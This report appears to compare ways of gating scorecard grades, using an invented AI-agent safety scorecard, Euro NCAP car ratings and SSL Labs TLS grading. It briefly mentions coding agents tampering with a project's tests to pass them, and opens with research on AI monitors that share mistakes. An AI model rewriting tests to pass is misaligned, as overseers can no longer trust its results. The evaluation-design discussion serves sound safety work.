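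Gorbett and colleagues tested how often pairs of AI models accept the same false claim, using 15 models from five families. With one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared mistakes was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the rate was slightly higher across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a model from another family does not guarantee a good backup. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A scorecard that accepts two AI monitors as backups for each other should require evidence that they fail on different cases.

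### A test for gated properties

These arguments suggest four conditions for giving a property a gate:

1. Its absence alone opens a path to serious harm, without any other protection having to fail.
2. No other property on the scorecard closes that path.
3. Other checks lose their meaning without it, so passing them counts for less than it seems to.
4. An assessor can observe it reliably.

The condition about serious harm identifies single points of failure, and the condition about other properties excludes barriers that have a working backup. Checks lose their meaning when the absence of a property is a common cause that can disable the protections they cover. This loss is a matter of degree, so a property that clearly meets the other conditions may deserve a gate even if some checks keep most of their value. Reliable observation matters because a gate lets one check decide the grade.

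Engineers and food inspectors use similar tests. NASA describes a worksheet that lists each fault, why it is a problem, what already compensates for it and whether it is under control. FAO's *Good Hygiene Practices (GHP) and HACCP Toolbox for Food Safety* (2023), guidance from the UN's food agency, defines a critical control point as a step essential to preventing or eliminating a hazard, or reducing it to an acceptable level. FAO advises businesses to review every step, because general hygiene may already be enough at some. For example, if a later cooking step kills the bacteria, an earlier wash usually isn't critical.

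Here is the test applied to the invented scorecard:

| Check | Serious harm if missing | Another check closes the path | Other checks lose their meaning | Reliably observable | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of executed code | yes, if the agent runs code | no | yes | yes, with test programs | if the agent runs code |
| Approval before irreversible actions | yes, if it can take them | no | partly | yes, in live runs | if it can take such actions |
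| Secrets protected | yes | no | yes | mostly | yes |
| Run limits | usually just a large bill | no | no | yes | only for some uses |
| Logging | not by itself | – | partly | yes | no |
| Automated tests | not by itself | – | no | yes | no |
| Input validation | sometimes | mostly | no | partly | no |
| Pinned dependencies | only after an outside break-in | no | no | yes | no |
| Documentation | not by itself | – | partly | yes | no |
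| Disclosure contact | not by itself | – | no | yes | no |

Protecting secrets is the clearest case. If the published code contains a working key, anyone who copies the code can use the key. The agent's sandbox, run limits and approval step can't prevent this, because a thief doesn't need to run the agent. Software can scan for keys in known formats but will miss unusual ones. An assessor should ignore keys that no longer work. Without a gate, an agent that passes everything else scores 90 and gets an A even if its published code contains working keys.

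Isolation is a harder case because a person could read every script before it runs, but approval does not replace isolation. The approval check only covers actions that nobody can undo, and it is often unclear what a script will do until it runs. A busy reviewer could easily miss a wrong folder name in a clean-up script. Without isolation, a script running with the agent's permissions may also be able to edit the logs, read keys stored on the host or start another program that ignores the run limits. Passing the checks on logs, keys and run limits is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. An assessor can observe isolation fairly directly. Naik and colleagues specify at least ten test programs, unseen by the developer, that try to read secrets, write outside the workspace or open a network connection, and the sandbox has to contain every attempt.

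Naik and colleagues illustrate the need for approval with a customer who asks an agent to cancel their last order. The agent cancels every order on the account instead. Input validation accepts each request because it is well formed. A sandbox doesn't help either, because the agent is using a tool it is supposed to use. The log will show what happened, but it can't restore the orders. It is hard to observe whether an approval step is active, because a setting can switch it off in production while it remains in the code.

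An agent that only reads and summarises documents doesn't need an approval step, and an agent that never runs code doesn't need isolation. The scorecard should leave out checks that don't apply to an agent, rather than give it credit for them. Naik and colleagues made this mistake in the version they tested, which gave agents with no consequential actions an adequate rating for controlling such actions. Their next version leaves the item out.

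It is harder to decide whether to gate run limits, as Naik and colleagues do. In their example, a tool error makes an agent retry all night, making tens of thousands of calls to the model. For most users, the result is an unpleasant bill, and the results of the other checks remain valid. A gate would be reasonable if a runaway agent could use up money that people depend on or overload someone else's service.

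Missing input validation should not limit the grade, because other protections back it up. A malformed request can do damage, but a person should see it before it could lead to an irreversible action, and the sandbox should contain the effects of any code in it. If the agent needs one of those protections and lacks it, another gate already limits its grade. Validation should still earn points, because a reviewer may approve a request without understanding it.

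An agent with unpinned dependencies can install a new version of outside software that an attacker has tampered with. A sandbox for generated code wouldn't stop the tampered software, because dependencies run as part of the agent. But the attacker has to get past somebody else's defences first, and pinning also carries risk, because the agent keeps any flaws in the old version until someone updates it. For these reasons, it seems better to treat pinning as a weight in the grade than as a gate.

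Logging, tests, documentation and a disclosure contact make failures rarer or easier to repair, but their absence doesn't cause serious harm by itself. Naik and colleagues still gate one part of documentation because nobody can judge an agent without knowing what it is for.

These verdicts apply to an agent that uses tools on behalf of other people, handles inputs it doesn't control and affects things outside itself. Naik and colleagues assume the same kind of agent and say that any particular deployment needs its own hazard analysis. For example, a lack of isolation would hardly matter on a disposable machine with no keys, no network and no important files.

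### Are gates as arbitrary as weights?

Choosing gates takes judgement, as choosing weights does. Naik and colleagues set theirs without outside experts and acknowledge that they haven't calibrated any of the thresholds. They rate "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its current task requires) as a high-severity property but don't gate it. They class it among practices that weren't yet common, but how common a practice is has little to do with how much harm its absence can cause.

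Even so, a wrong gate is easier to detect than a wrong weight. No experiment could show that isolation should weigh 15 points rather than 12. But the isolation gate rests on the claim that one bad script could wipe the host machine, and an assessor can test that on a spare machine. If something else stops the script every time, isolation has a backup and the gate should be removed.

People also tend to agree more easily about failure than about success. NASA gives the example of an aircraft that buyers want to fly high, fast and far with a heavy load. They may disagree about whether the finished design is a success, but nobody will dispute that a crash is a failure. The safety analysis of the Minuteman missile needed only three fault trees, one for accidental ignition and two for different kinds of unintended launch. A committee that can't agree on how much logging matters compared with testing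 might still agree that an agent mustn't destroy its users' files.

Rough numbers can also help in choosing which properties to gate. One measure NASA describes is how much more likely the undesired event becomes if a particular fault is certain to occur. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 5% chance of writing a destructive script in a given year, and that its sandbox would fail to contain the script 2% of the time. The chance of damage is then 0.1%. Without the sandbox it is 5%, or 50 times as high. If poor documentation led users to set confusing tasks and raised the chance of a destructive script to 6%, the chance of damage with the sandbox would be 0.12%, only 1.2 times as high. When the gap is this wide, the choice of gate isn't very arbitrary, because these guesses could be wrong by a factor of five without changing it. NASA reports that often only 10% to 20% of the basic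 events in a fault tree contribute significantly, and that their importance tends to fall into groups that differ by orders of magnitude.

The choice of gates remains partly arbitrary, because someone has to decide which harms are serious, and a fault tree includes only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. NASA also warns of "mistaking form for substance", when an analysis turns into filling in forms. Mistakes matter more with gates than with weights, because adding one gate can lower an agent's grade from an A to a D. For each gate, the designer should therefore publish the harm, the path that leads to it and why no other check blocks that path. If nobody can explain this for a property, it should have a weight but no gate.

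## The forms a gate can take

Designers who gate a scorecard on isolation also have to choose how the gate affects the grade. The invented scorecard caps the grade at a D. Designers could use at least six other rules, and depending on the rule, the example agent gets a B, a D, an F or no grade.

### Seven rules and their formulas

In these formulas, T is the weighted total, S is the final score, and g is 1 if the system has the gated property and 0 if it doesn't.

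A hard fail sets the score to zero when the property is missing:

S = g × T

Vrdoljak and colleagues give a coding agent a zero when it has tampered with a project's tests. This makes sense because an agent that can rewrite the tests can pass all of them, which makes its other results worthless. But an agent without isolation may still have decent logs and documentation, which a zero would hide.

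A cap sets a maximum score, c, and has no effect on a score that is already lower:

S = T if g = 1, and S = min(T, c) if g = 0

The cap can apply to the letter grade instead of the points, as it does on the invented scorecard and at SSL Labs, a service that grades the encryption of websites.

Taking the minimum turns every component into a gate, with its own score as the cap:

S = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

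FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic products, applies this rule across its areas. The rule would work badly for single pass-or-fail checks, since an agent that lacked only a disclosure contact would score zero. It works better if the designers first add up the checks within a few broad areas. The invented scorecard could have three: control (isolation, approval and run limits, 40 points), security (secrets, input validation, pinned dependencies and disclosure contact, 35 points) and upkeep (logging, tests and documentation, 25 points). The example agent has 25 of the 40 points for control, or 62.5%, and full marks in the other two areas. Its overall score is therefore 62.5, set by its lowest area.

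The grade depends heavily on how the checks are grouped. If the designers merged control and security, the agent's worst area would score 60 of 75 points, or 80%, which is a B. Within an area, passing some checks still makes up for failing others, so a large area can hide a failure just as a long scorecard can.

A fixed deduction takes d points from any system that lacks the property:

S = T − d × (1 − g)

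A fixed deduction for a missing property is a form of weighted total, not a true gate. Taking 20 points from agents without isolation is equivalent to raising isolation's weight from 15 to 35 and every grade boundary by 20. As with the heavier weight, an agent without isolation can get at most a D on the short scorecard. But on the longer version, which adds 100 points of easy checks, the example agent would get 165 points out of 200, or 82.5%, which is a B. The official US hospital ratings provide examples of both a cap and a deduction.

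A count rule tolerates one critical failure but not two. If k is the number of critical properties that a system lacks, then:

S = T if k ≤ 1, and S = min(T, c) if k ≥ 2

This suits protections that back each other up, but not single points of failure such as missing isolation.

In screening, assessors check for the gated property before scoring anything. Systems that lack it get no score, and the rest get T. This is Einhorn's conjunctive rule, limited to the gated properties. It saves assessors from running nine more checks on an agent that has already failed the most important one. But if the published list omits the agent, readers can't tell whether it failed or nobody assessed it.

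The veto comes from the ELECTRE methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. These methods compare options two at a time. Option a outranks option b if both of these conditions hold:

- the checks on which a does at least as well as b have a combined weight of at least s
- xⱼ(b) − xⱼ(a) ≤ vⱼ for every check j

The weights sum to 1, s is the majority the designer requires, and vⱼ is the veto threshold for check j. If a trails b by more than vⱼ on any check j, a can't outrank b, however well it does on the other checks.

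Suppose s is 0.75 and the example agent is compared with a rival that lacks only logging and automated tests. The example agent does at least as well as the rival on checks with 85% of the weight, and the rival does at least as well as the example agent on checks with 80%. Both shares exceed s, so each agent outranks the other and the method treats them as equals. If isolation has a veto threshold of 0.5, the example agent no longer outranks the rival, because it trails by 1 on that check, and the rival comes out ahead. If the rival also lacked approval before irreversible actions, and approval had a veto too, neither agent would outrank the other and the method would leave them unranked.

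When a check is scored on a scale, a veto depends on the size of the gap between two agents' scores. Suppose the isolation check counts how many of ten test programs the sandbox contains, and the veto threshold is a gap of 4. An agent that scores 7 can still outrank one that scores 10, but an agent that scores 5 can't, because the gap of 5 exceeds the threshold.

Greco and colleagues point out that ELECTRE methods produce relations between pairs of options rather than a single value for each one, which is awkward for a published grade. Designers can avoid this problem by comparing each agent with a reference profile for each grade instead of with other agents. If the profile for a C includes isolation as a criterion with a veto, and the profile for a D doesn't, the example agent gets a D, so a veto used this way works much like a cap.

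### The geometric mean as partial compensation

The geometric mean is a milder option. Caperna gives the version with weights, which sum to 1:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

In the Joint Research Centre's training slides, Caperna compares it with the arithmetic mean for an imaginary country with equally weighted scores of 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation.

| Change in the following year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
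|---|---|---|
| none | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| water +1 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| sanitation +1 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| water +1, sanitation −1 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| water −1, sanitation +1 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Under the arithmetic mean, the country gains as much from improving its water as from improving its very poor sanitation, so it can trade one for the other without changing its score. Under the geometric mean, the same trade lowers the score from 4.9 to 3.4, because the rate of exchange depends on the component scores. With equal weights, offsetting a small loss on component j takes a gain xᵣ/xⱼ times as large on component r. Here that ratio is 8.6/1.4, so it takes about six units of water to make up for one unit of sanitation.

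In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. A country with component values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would have an arithmetic mean of 0.70 and a geometric mean of 0.62. A rich country can still make up for poor health or schooling under the geometric mean, but less easily than before.

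The geometric mean puts a ceiling on the grade. If one component has a weight of w and a score of x (between 0 and 1), the highest possible grade is xʷ, reached when every other component is perfect. A component with a weight of one third and a score of 0.3 limits the grade to 0.67. The ceiling falls to zero as x does, but it is high for middling scores. On the invented scorecard, control has a weight of 0.40 and the example agent scores 0.625 there, so its ceiling is 0.625^0.40 = 0.83, which is still a B.

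The formula would give a score of zero for any failure, even a missing disclosure contact, if it were applied directly to the ten pass-or-fail checks. Designers who want to use it have to group the checks first. The European Skills Index, one of Caperna's examples, takes arithmetic averages within its dimensions and a geometric average across them.

### The example agent under every rule

The next table also includes a worse agent, which lacks isolation and has a working key in its published code. Its weighted total is 75. Every cap is set at D, and the deduction is 20 points for each missing gated property. The count rule treats isolation, approval and protected secrets as critical.

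| Rule | Example agent | Agent that also exposes a key |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted total, no gate | 85, B | 75, C |
| Hard fail | 0, F | 0, F |
| Cap | D | D |
| Minimum of the three areas | 62.5, D | 62.5, D |
| Deduction | 65, D | 35, F |
| Count rule | 85, B | D |
| Screening | no grade | no grade |
| Veto against grade profiles | D | D |
| Geometric mean of the three areas | 82.9, B | 73.7, C |

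The hard fail and screening ignore the example agent's 85 points. The cap, the minimum and the veto use those points only to confirm that the agent has earned at least a D. The deduction keeps every difference between agents and is the only rule here that gives the example agent a D and the worse agent a lower grade. The count rule has no effect until there is a second critical failure.

The geometric mean leaves the example agent with a B because the formula includes only the overall control score of 62.5%, not whether isolation is missing. An agent that has isolation but no approval step could equally get that score. If isolation were a separate area, the geometric mean would be zero. Partial compensation helps discourage lopsided results, but it can't be relied on to catch one particular failure.

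### What each rule rewards and reveals

Four things matter when choosing between these rules: whether fixing the failure always improves the result, whether other improvements still change it, how far it jumps when the agent gains the missing property, and how much a reader can learn from it about the agent's other properties. The last column of this table shows the weighted totals the example agent could have, given its result and the fact that it lacks isolation.

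| Rule | Does adding isolation always improve the result? | Do other improvements show without isolation? | Example agent, before and after adding isolation | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard fail | no | no | 0 to 100 | 0–85 |
| Cap | no | only up to a D | D to A | 60–85 |
| Minimum of areas | no | only in the worst area | 62.5 to 100 | 70–85 |
| Deduction | yes | yes | 65 to 100 | 85 |
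| Count rule | no | yes, until a second critical failure | 85 to 100 | 85 |
| Screening | no | no | no grade to A | 0–85 |
| Geometric mean of areas | yes, unless an area scores zero | yes | 82.9 to 100 | 85 |

Adding isolation may not improve a capped grade, because another gate can still limit it. The agent that exposes a key would rise from 75 points to 90, but it would keep its D until someone revoked the key. That grade seems to describe the agent accurately, though it's discouraging for a developer who has just spent a month building a sandbox. The count rule rewards isolation too much. With isolation, the agent would have only one critical failure left and would get an A, even though anyone could still copy its key.

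Screening can make an improvement look bad. An agent that adds isolation but fails most of the other checks goes from no grade to an F, which some buyers will find more alarming than a missing grade.

Developers also need a reason to work on everything else while the gated property is missing. Under a cap at D, an agent with 45 points can still rise from an F by adding logs and tests, but points beyond 60 don't change the grade. Under a hard fail, no improvement elsewhere changes it. An easy remedy is to publish the total and the name of the gate next to the grade, as in "D, limited by missing isolation, 85 points". This also distinguishes the agent from an isolated one that got a D for mediocre results on everything.

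A big jump in the grade is reasonable if the risk jumps as well. In the earlier illustration, removing the sandbox made damage fifty times as likely, and a fall from A to D hardly overstates that difference. A big jump is harder to justify when the property comes in degrees. If an agent whose sandbox contains nine of ten test programs gets a D and one that contains all ten gets an A, a single unlucky test can move the grade by three letters. A series of caps would make the change more gradual, for example a D below seven programs, a C for seven or eight, and a B for nine.

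For isolation, I would expect most designers to end up with a cap.

### How high to set the cap

A cap should be below every grade whose public meaning would be false for a system that lacks the property. To find it, the designers write down what each grade means to readers and check the grades from the highest down. The meanings here are invented, like the rest of the scorecard.

| Grade | What the grade tells a reader | True of an agent without isolation? |
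|---|---|---|
| A | safe for everyday use, no known weaknesses of any importance | no |
| B | safe for everyday use, with minor weaknesses | no |
| C | safe for everyday use if you take the usual precautions | no |
| D | has a serious weakness, so use it only where a failure can do little damage | yes |
| F | not fit to use anywhere | no |

C is the lowest passing grade whose description doesn't fit an agent without isolation, so the cap belongs at D. An F would be too harsh, because the agent may be perfectly usable on a disposable machine with no keys or important files. An F would also fail to distinguish this agent from one that is bad at everything.

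Other properties can have other caps. For example, the designers could gate run limits. The danger of missing run limits is usually a large bill, which a user can prevent by setting a spending limit with the model provider, a fairly common precaution. Missing run limits would therefore be inconsistent with an A or a B but not with a C, so the cap would be C. When an agent triggers several gates, the lowest cap applies.

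A cap on points must also be below 100 minus the weight of the gated check to have any effect, because that is the highest score an agent can get without passing the check. No agent without isolation can score more than 85, so a cap at B would never lower a grade.

The cap should depend on how readers understand the grade, which may differ from the official definition. For example, if the scorecard defines a C as "adequate with reservations" but buyers treat everything above a D as approved, the buyers' reading should determine the cap. Designers could learn how people read a grade by showing it to them and asking where they would run the agent.

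### Euro NCAP's car ratings

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car can earn up to 100 points in each of four stages. Safe Driving covers features such as seatbelt reminders and driver monitoring, Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and steering, Crash Protection covers the crash tests, and Post-Crash Safety covers what helps rescuers. Points add up within each stage, but the car's worst stage determines its star rating.

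| Stars | Standard threshold for every stage | Safe Driving in 2026 | Crash Avoidance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The lower thresholds give manufacturers time to adapt. In 2027, the Crash Avoidance thresholds rise to the standard level, while the Safe Driving thresholds rise by 10 points but remain 10 points below the standard.

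Euro NCAP does weight the stages, at 20% each for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance, 50% for Crash Protection and 10% for Post-Crash Safety. It uses these weights only to pick the best cars in each class at the end of the year. It therefore ranks cars against each other by a weighted sum and judges each one on its own by minimums, which fits Dawes's distinction quite well.

The minimum can let a minor component limit the whole grade. Rescue information, mainly sheets that show emergency crews how a car is built, is worth 40 of the 100 points for Post-Crash Safety. A car without any can score at most 60 in that stage and get at most three stars, even if it is perfect in every other respect and its weighted average is 96. Missing rescue sheets can cost lives, but only after a crash has happened, and I doubt that they would pass the earlier test for a gate. They limit the grade anyway because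 a minimum makes every component a gate, whether or not it passes that test.

Thresholds also let a small difference in score change the grade. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so 79.879 becomes 79 and misses the fifth star. To soften this effect, the 2026 rules let a car use up to 5 surplus points from one stage to fill a gap in a neighbouring one. Surplus points from Crash Avoidance can go to Safe Driving or Crash Protection, but those two can't share points with each other, and Post-Crash Safety is excluded. The protocol describes the rule as mainly a way to make the rating more mathematically stable. It adds that technology in neighbouring stages partly addresses the same crashes, which is also the reason to allow compensation between barriers that back each other up.

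#### A cap for single body regions

Euro NCAP also has a cap, because adding up points within Crash Protection could hide a dangerous result for one part of the body. A car can get no more than four stars if any listed body region is red, which means the region scores zero. For people in the car, the list covers the head, neck, chest and abdomen, plus the pelvis in side impacts. A red lower leg in a frontal crash doesn't trigger the cap.

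This cap has become more important because Euro NCAP dropped a stricter rule. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that the old adult score used the worse of the driver's and passenger's results for each body region. The 2026 rules score every seat separately and add up the results. This allows dummies of different sizes in the same seat and, according to the researchers, gives a more detailed picture of the car than taking the minimum did. With the minimum gone, the four-star cap guards against the worst cases.

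Within a body region, the worst measurement sets the score. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026), the head scores zero if it hits something hard and HIC15, a measure calculated from the head's acceleration, reaches 700. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2017) equated that value with a 20% risk of serious injury. A car could therefore expose its driver to that risk in a test crash and still get four stars if it did well enough elsewhere. This would mislead anyone who takes four stars to mean good protection all round, so the four-star cap is low enough only if the public understands that a four-star car may have one bad failure.

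#### Tests that score zero

Some failures remove all of a car's points for a test. The 2017 protocol calls this capping, which this report classes as a hard fail. It applies when a reading for a critical body region exceeds a set limit, although in the full-width frontal test the car loses only the points for the dummy concerned. The 2026 protocols still have capping limits, including an HIC15 limit of 700. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Modifiers* (2026) also caps the score of the pole test, in which the car slides sideways into a pole, if the dummy's head touches the pole.

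The same test also uses screening. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026), laboratories skip the pole test and award zero points if the car has no head protection on the side of the impact, since crashing it would reveal little.

A hard fail that zeroes one test can still leave a car with enough points for five stars, because the other tests can make up for the loss. The fifth star requires 80 points for Crash Protection. A car that loses all 10 points for the pole test could still have 90, and one that loses all 20 points for the offset frontal test could still have 80. On points alone, both could get five stars. Preventing this requires a second gate on the overall grade, such as the four-star cap for red body regions.

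Euro NCAP also uses gates to decide whether other points count. A car must earn at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists when it hits them before it can earn any of the 20 points for avoiding frontal collisions with them. According to the protocol, the two kinds of protection work better together. A car that narrowly misses the minimum can lose 20 points in a different stage, the equivalent of two star levels.

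A similar rule applies only to cars with assisted driving. They must score at least half marks for monitoring the driver and for sharing control before they can earn any of the 30 points for driver engagement. Losing those points leaves a maximum of 70 for Safe Driving, which is enough for five stars in 2026 and 2027 but won't be once the standard threshold of 80 applies, even with 5 points from Crash Avoidance.

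## Security and reliability grades that use gates

Euro NCAP can publish its thresholds a year or more ahead because car crashes change slowly. SSL Labs, a free service from the security company Qualys, has had to add gates within days of a new attack. It grades how well a website's server is set up for TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a site.

### How SSL Labs turns a server into a letter

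F5's *Security Sidebar*, a guide from a maker of network equipment, describes the SSL Labs grading procedure as of early 2018. SSL Labs first inspects the certificate, the digital ID a browser uses to check that it has reached the right site. An expired, self-signed or revoked certificate scores zero, whatever the rest of the server is like. Some certificate faults have their own letter grade. According to Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process*, a certificate issued for a different site name gets a T and a revoked one gets an F.

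SSL Labs then scores the server in three categories.

| Category | Weight | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol support | 30% | average of the best and worst versions on offer: 100 for TLS 1.2, 95 for TLS 1.1, 90 for TLS 1.0, 80 for SSL 3.0 and nothing for SSL 2.0 |
| Key exchange | 30% | 80 for a 1024-bit key, 90 for 2048 bits, 100 for 4096 bits, 0 for a key with a known fatal flaw |
| Cipher strength | 40% | average of the strongest and weakest ciphers on offer: 20 below 128 bits, 80 from 128 bits, 100 from 256 bits |

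A total of 80 or more earns an A, 65 a B, 50 a C, 35 a D and 20 an E. But a zero in any category makes the whole total zero. For example, a key generated by a faulty version of the Debian operating system triggers this rule because attackers can guess it. Without the rule, a server with such a key and full marks elsewhere would score 70 and get a B. SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse*, a monthly survey of 150,000 popular sites, explains that the grading is so strict because weak keys defeat security "even when everything else is well configured".

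SSL 2.0 is badly broken and scores 0, but the zero rule doesn't apply to a server that also offers TLS 1.2, because the server averages 50 for protocol support. With a 4096-bit key and ciphers from 168 to 256 bits, that server scores 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 81, which is an A. SSL Labs therefore has a separate rule that gives any server offering SSL 2.0 an F. F5 also lists an explicit penalty for ciphers weaker than 112 bits, which SSL Labs added because its formula hadn't penalised them enough.

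These extra rules come last in the procedure. Some cap the grade and others fail the server outright, and they can overrule a very good total. Take a web server in March 2016 that offers TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, has a 2048-bit RSA key and accepts ciphers of 128 and 256 bits:

- Protocol support: (100 + 90)/2 = 95
- Key exchange: 90
- Cipher strength: (100 + 80)/2 = 90
- Total: 0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 90 = 91.5

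On points, that is comfortably an A. But suppose the company uses the same key on an old mail server that still accepts SSL 2.0. Researchers had just published an attack called DROWN, which lets an intruder use the mail server to decrypt the web server's traffic. *DROWN grading update* (Ristic, 2016) announced that SSL Labs would give an F to any server vulnerable to DROWN, even one that didn't support SSL 2.0 itself, so the web server gets an F. If someone turns off SSL 2.0 on the mail server, the web server goes back to an A without any change to its own configuration.

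No weighting of the three categories could have produced that F, because none of them covers other servers. A gate can depend on evidence outside the weighted total, as long as a check collects it.

Over time, the gates came to determine most of the grading. F5 reports that SSL Labs stopped showing the numerical score because the letter was more useful. Ivan Ristic, who created the service, later called the numerical system "largely obsolete" in *SSL Labs Grading Redesign (Preview 1)* (2017). The open-source tool testssl.sh applies the SSL Labs rules, and a comment in its code, shown in Larsen's *feat* (2025), notes that there's no point in calculating a score once a server has an F. Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric dropped the weights altogether in *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021). They graded sites in seven categories and took the lowest grade.

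### How the caps followed the threats

| In force from | Fault | Best possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | no TLS 1.2 | B |
| December 2014 | offers SSL 3.0 | B, or C if vulnerable to the POODLE attack |
| May 2015 | no TLS 1.2 | C |
| March 2016 | vulnerable to DROWN | F |
| March 2018 | no forward secrecy | B |
| March 2018 | vulnerable to the ROBOT attack | F |
| January 2020 | offers TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | B |
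| 2025 | no TLS 1.3 | A- |

When SSL Labs began to require TLS 1.2 for an A, only about 20% of servers supported it (Ristic, 2014, *SSL Labs*), so about four in five could get no more than a B. Without this gate, lacking TLS 1.2 would have had little effect on a server's score. A server that offers only TLS 1.0 scores 90 for protocol support and one that offers only TLS 1.2 scores 100, a difference of 3 points in the weighted total.

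SSL Labs used the cap partly to change behaviour. *SSL Labs end of year 2014 updates* (Ristic, 2014) describes continuing to "nudge site operators to improve their configurations". SSL Labs can introduce a cap for that purpose before a property is common, but the B then reflects how it wants servers to be configured as well as how dangerous they are now.

SSL Labs took longer to cap grades for missing forward secrecy, which prevents an attacker who steals a server's long-term key from decrypting traffic recorded earlier. From January 2014, servers without it got a warning, which reduced an A to A-. Qualys' *Announcing SSL Labs Grading Changes for 2017* (2016) said that SSL Labs would soon require forward secrecy for an A, and estimated that this would affect roughly 7% of the sites then getting one. About 43% of sites had an A, so this was about 3% of all sites. The cap took effect in March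 2018, as Qualys' *SSL Labs Grading Update* (2018) had announced a month earlier. By then it lowered the grades of few sites, unlike the TLS 1.2 cap.

To apply its forward secrecy gate, SSL Labs simulates connections from more than 60 browsers. It penalises a cipher without forward secrecy only if a browser that supports forward secrecy ends up using that cipher. Servers therefore don't lose marks for an option that hardly anyone uses, but their grades depend on which browsers are simulated. In a comment on the 2018 announcement, one administrator complained that a company's internal servers were stuck at B because of old browsers that nobody there used. Another site, capped at C for an outdated cipher, rose to A+ without any change to the server. Qualys explained that it had updated the simulated browsers, which no longer chose that cipher.

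*SSL Labs Grade Change for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 Protocols* (Qualys, 2018) sets out the January 2020 cap, which, unlike the 2014 cap, applies to servers that offer old versions of TLS even if they also offer new ones. A server that supported everything from TLS 1.0 to TLS 1.2 could have had an A+ before the change and a B after it. The gate's requirement had changed from supporting a good protocol to supporting no bad ones.

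The current guide dates from May 2025, according to Larsen's update to testssl.sh, and replaced one from January 2020. Its main changes are mild. Qualys (2025) limits servers to an A- if they lack either TLS 1.3 or a valid HSTS setting, which tells browsers never to connect to the site without encryption. It also dropped a check for defences against protocol downgrades, which TLS 1.3 makes unnecessary. The guide's version number is 2009r. When the letters began, Ristic (2013) explained in *SSL Labs Update Increases Security Requirements* that keeping the year means the guide is conceptually still the 2009 one. The redesign Ristic previewed in 2017 seems never to have replaced it.

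Other bodies are now stricter. NIST (2026) announced in November that its next guidelines will change TLS 1.2 support on servers from "should" to "may". The service How's My SSL? grades browsers and other programs that connect to servers. From 14 December 2026, it will rate a program "Bad" if it connects with TLS 1.2 or lacks a key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers (*TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes*, 2026). For the six months before that, it rates such programs "Improvable".

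### What server operators object to

The loudest complaint was that SSL Labs gave no warning in May 2015 when it lowered the cap for servers without TLS 1.2 from B to C. Ristic (2015), in *SSL Labs*, defended the change, arguing that TLS 1.0 was obsolete, but admitted that the lack of warning was a mistake and promised at least a month's notice in future. Qualys gave more than a year's notice of the cap on TLS 1.0 and 1.1, though it brought the date forward from March to January 2020. One operator still asked for more time for TLS 1.1 because it had customers with old browsers. Qualys replied that it was following the browser makers, who were about to drop both versions.

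Advance notice of a grade change works for a protocol that is slowly going out of date. An immediate F is easier to defend for an attack like DROWN, because every week of notice would leave a misleading A on servers that intruders can already break into.

Operators also found that a cap can hide other faults in their servers. The administrator with the internal servers couldn't tell whether fixing anything else would help, because the grade stayed at B either way. SSL Labs lists the individual findings, but it doesn't show what the grade would be without the cap.

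Another commenter asked why vulnerability to the ROBOT attack, which exploits an old way of exchanging keys, earned a server an F when a different Qualys product rated its severity at only 4.3 out of 10. The F describes the whole server rather than the single flaw that the severity score rates. Still, an F should mean that the flaw makes the encryption close to worthless, which a severity of 4.3 doesn't suggest.

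This is partly a problem of definitions. Ristic acknowledged in 2017 that the grades had no defined meanings, which made it hard to keep the grading consistent. Qualys has since published short descriptions, but they suit grades based on weighted totals better than grades limited by caps. A B means "Fair security, multiple issues identified", but a server gets a B even if its only issue is that it still offers TLS 1.1.

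### Did servers change after a cap?

Some servers did improve, but it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the grades. About 20% of servers supported TLS 1.2 when SSL Labs began capping the grades of those without it in January 2014, and about 60% did by May 2015. But modern browsers had also begun to support TLS 1.2 in 2013, and servers gain new protocols whenever their owners upgrade the software. We can't separate the cap's effect from these other causes because there is no similar group of ungraded servers for comparison.

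RC4, a cipher with known weaknesses, declined more slowly. SSL Labs capped servers that supported it at B in December 2014. Kario (2015), in *TLS scan results for March 2015*, a survey of nearly half a million popular sites, reported a 10% fall in RC4 support. Three months later, *TLS scan results for June 2015* (2015) still found it on 53% of sites. The body that writes internet standards had banned RC4 from TLS in February 2015, so the fall reported in March could have come from the ban, the SSL Labs cap or something else. APNIC's *Coming of age* (2018), which summarises a study of 319 billion connections, found that RC4 took several years to fade after researchers discovered attacks on it. By contrast, servers changed very quickly after Heartbleed, a bug that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory.

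The 2020 cap seems to have had less effect. *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021) found that about 50% of web servers still supported TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021, more than a year after the cap took effect. The share had been almost the same six months earlier. The count covers every web server on the internet, including those built into office equipment whose owners probably don't know about SSL Labs. Popular sites may have dropped the old versions faster.

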